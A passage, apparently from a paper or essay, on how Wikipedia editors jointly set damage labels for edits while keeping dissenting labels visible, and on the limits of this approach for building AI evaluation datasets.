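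Suppose three editors call an edit damaging and two do not. The two explain that the edit is badly written but corrects a wrong date, and the others agree that this makes it worth keeping. The group sets the primary label to "not damaging". If one editor still disagrees, their own label remains on the page. Someone testing an AI tool can then compare its output with the community's decision and also see that the case was disputed. Neither a majority label nor a discussion that ends in a single answer would show that dispute.

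In a field study on Wikipedia, editors also used the system to refine the label definitions and decide which edits belonged in the dataset. CALMA's participants did something similar with their axes, but the Wikipedia editors worked in writing and without a meeting.

Wikipedia is a favourable setting for this because its editors share a purpose, have written policies to appeal to, and are used to arguing on discussion pages. A random sample of the public has none of these advantages, and few people would return to a page several times to defend a label. Most Wikipedia edits don't need discussion, so editors can concentrate on the disputed ones. Writing down objections doesn't give editors equal influence, however. An experienced editor who knows the policies may win an argument about the primary label against a newcomer with a good point, although others can still find the newcomer's label.
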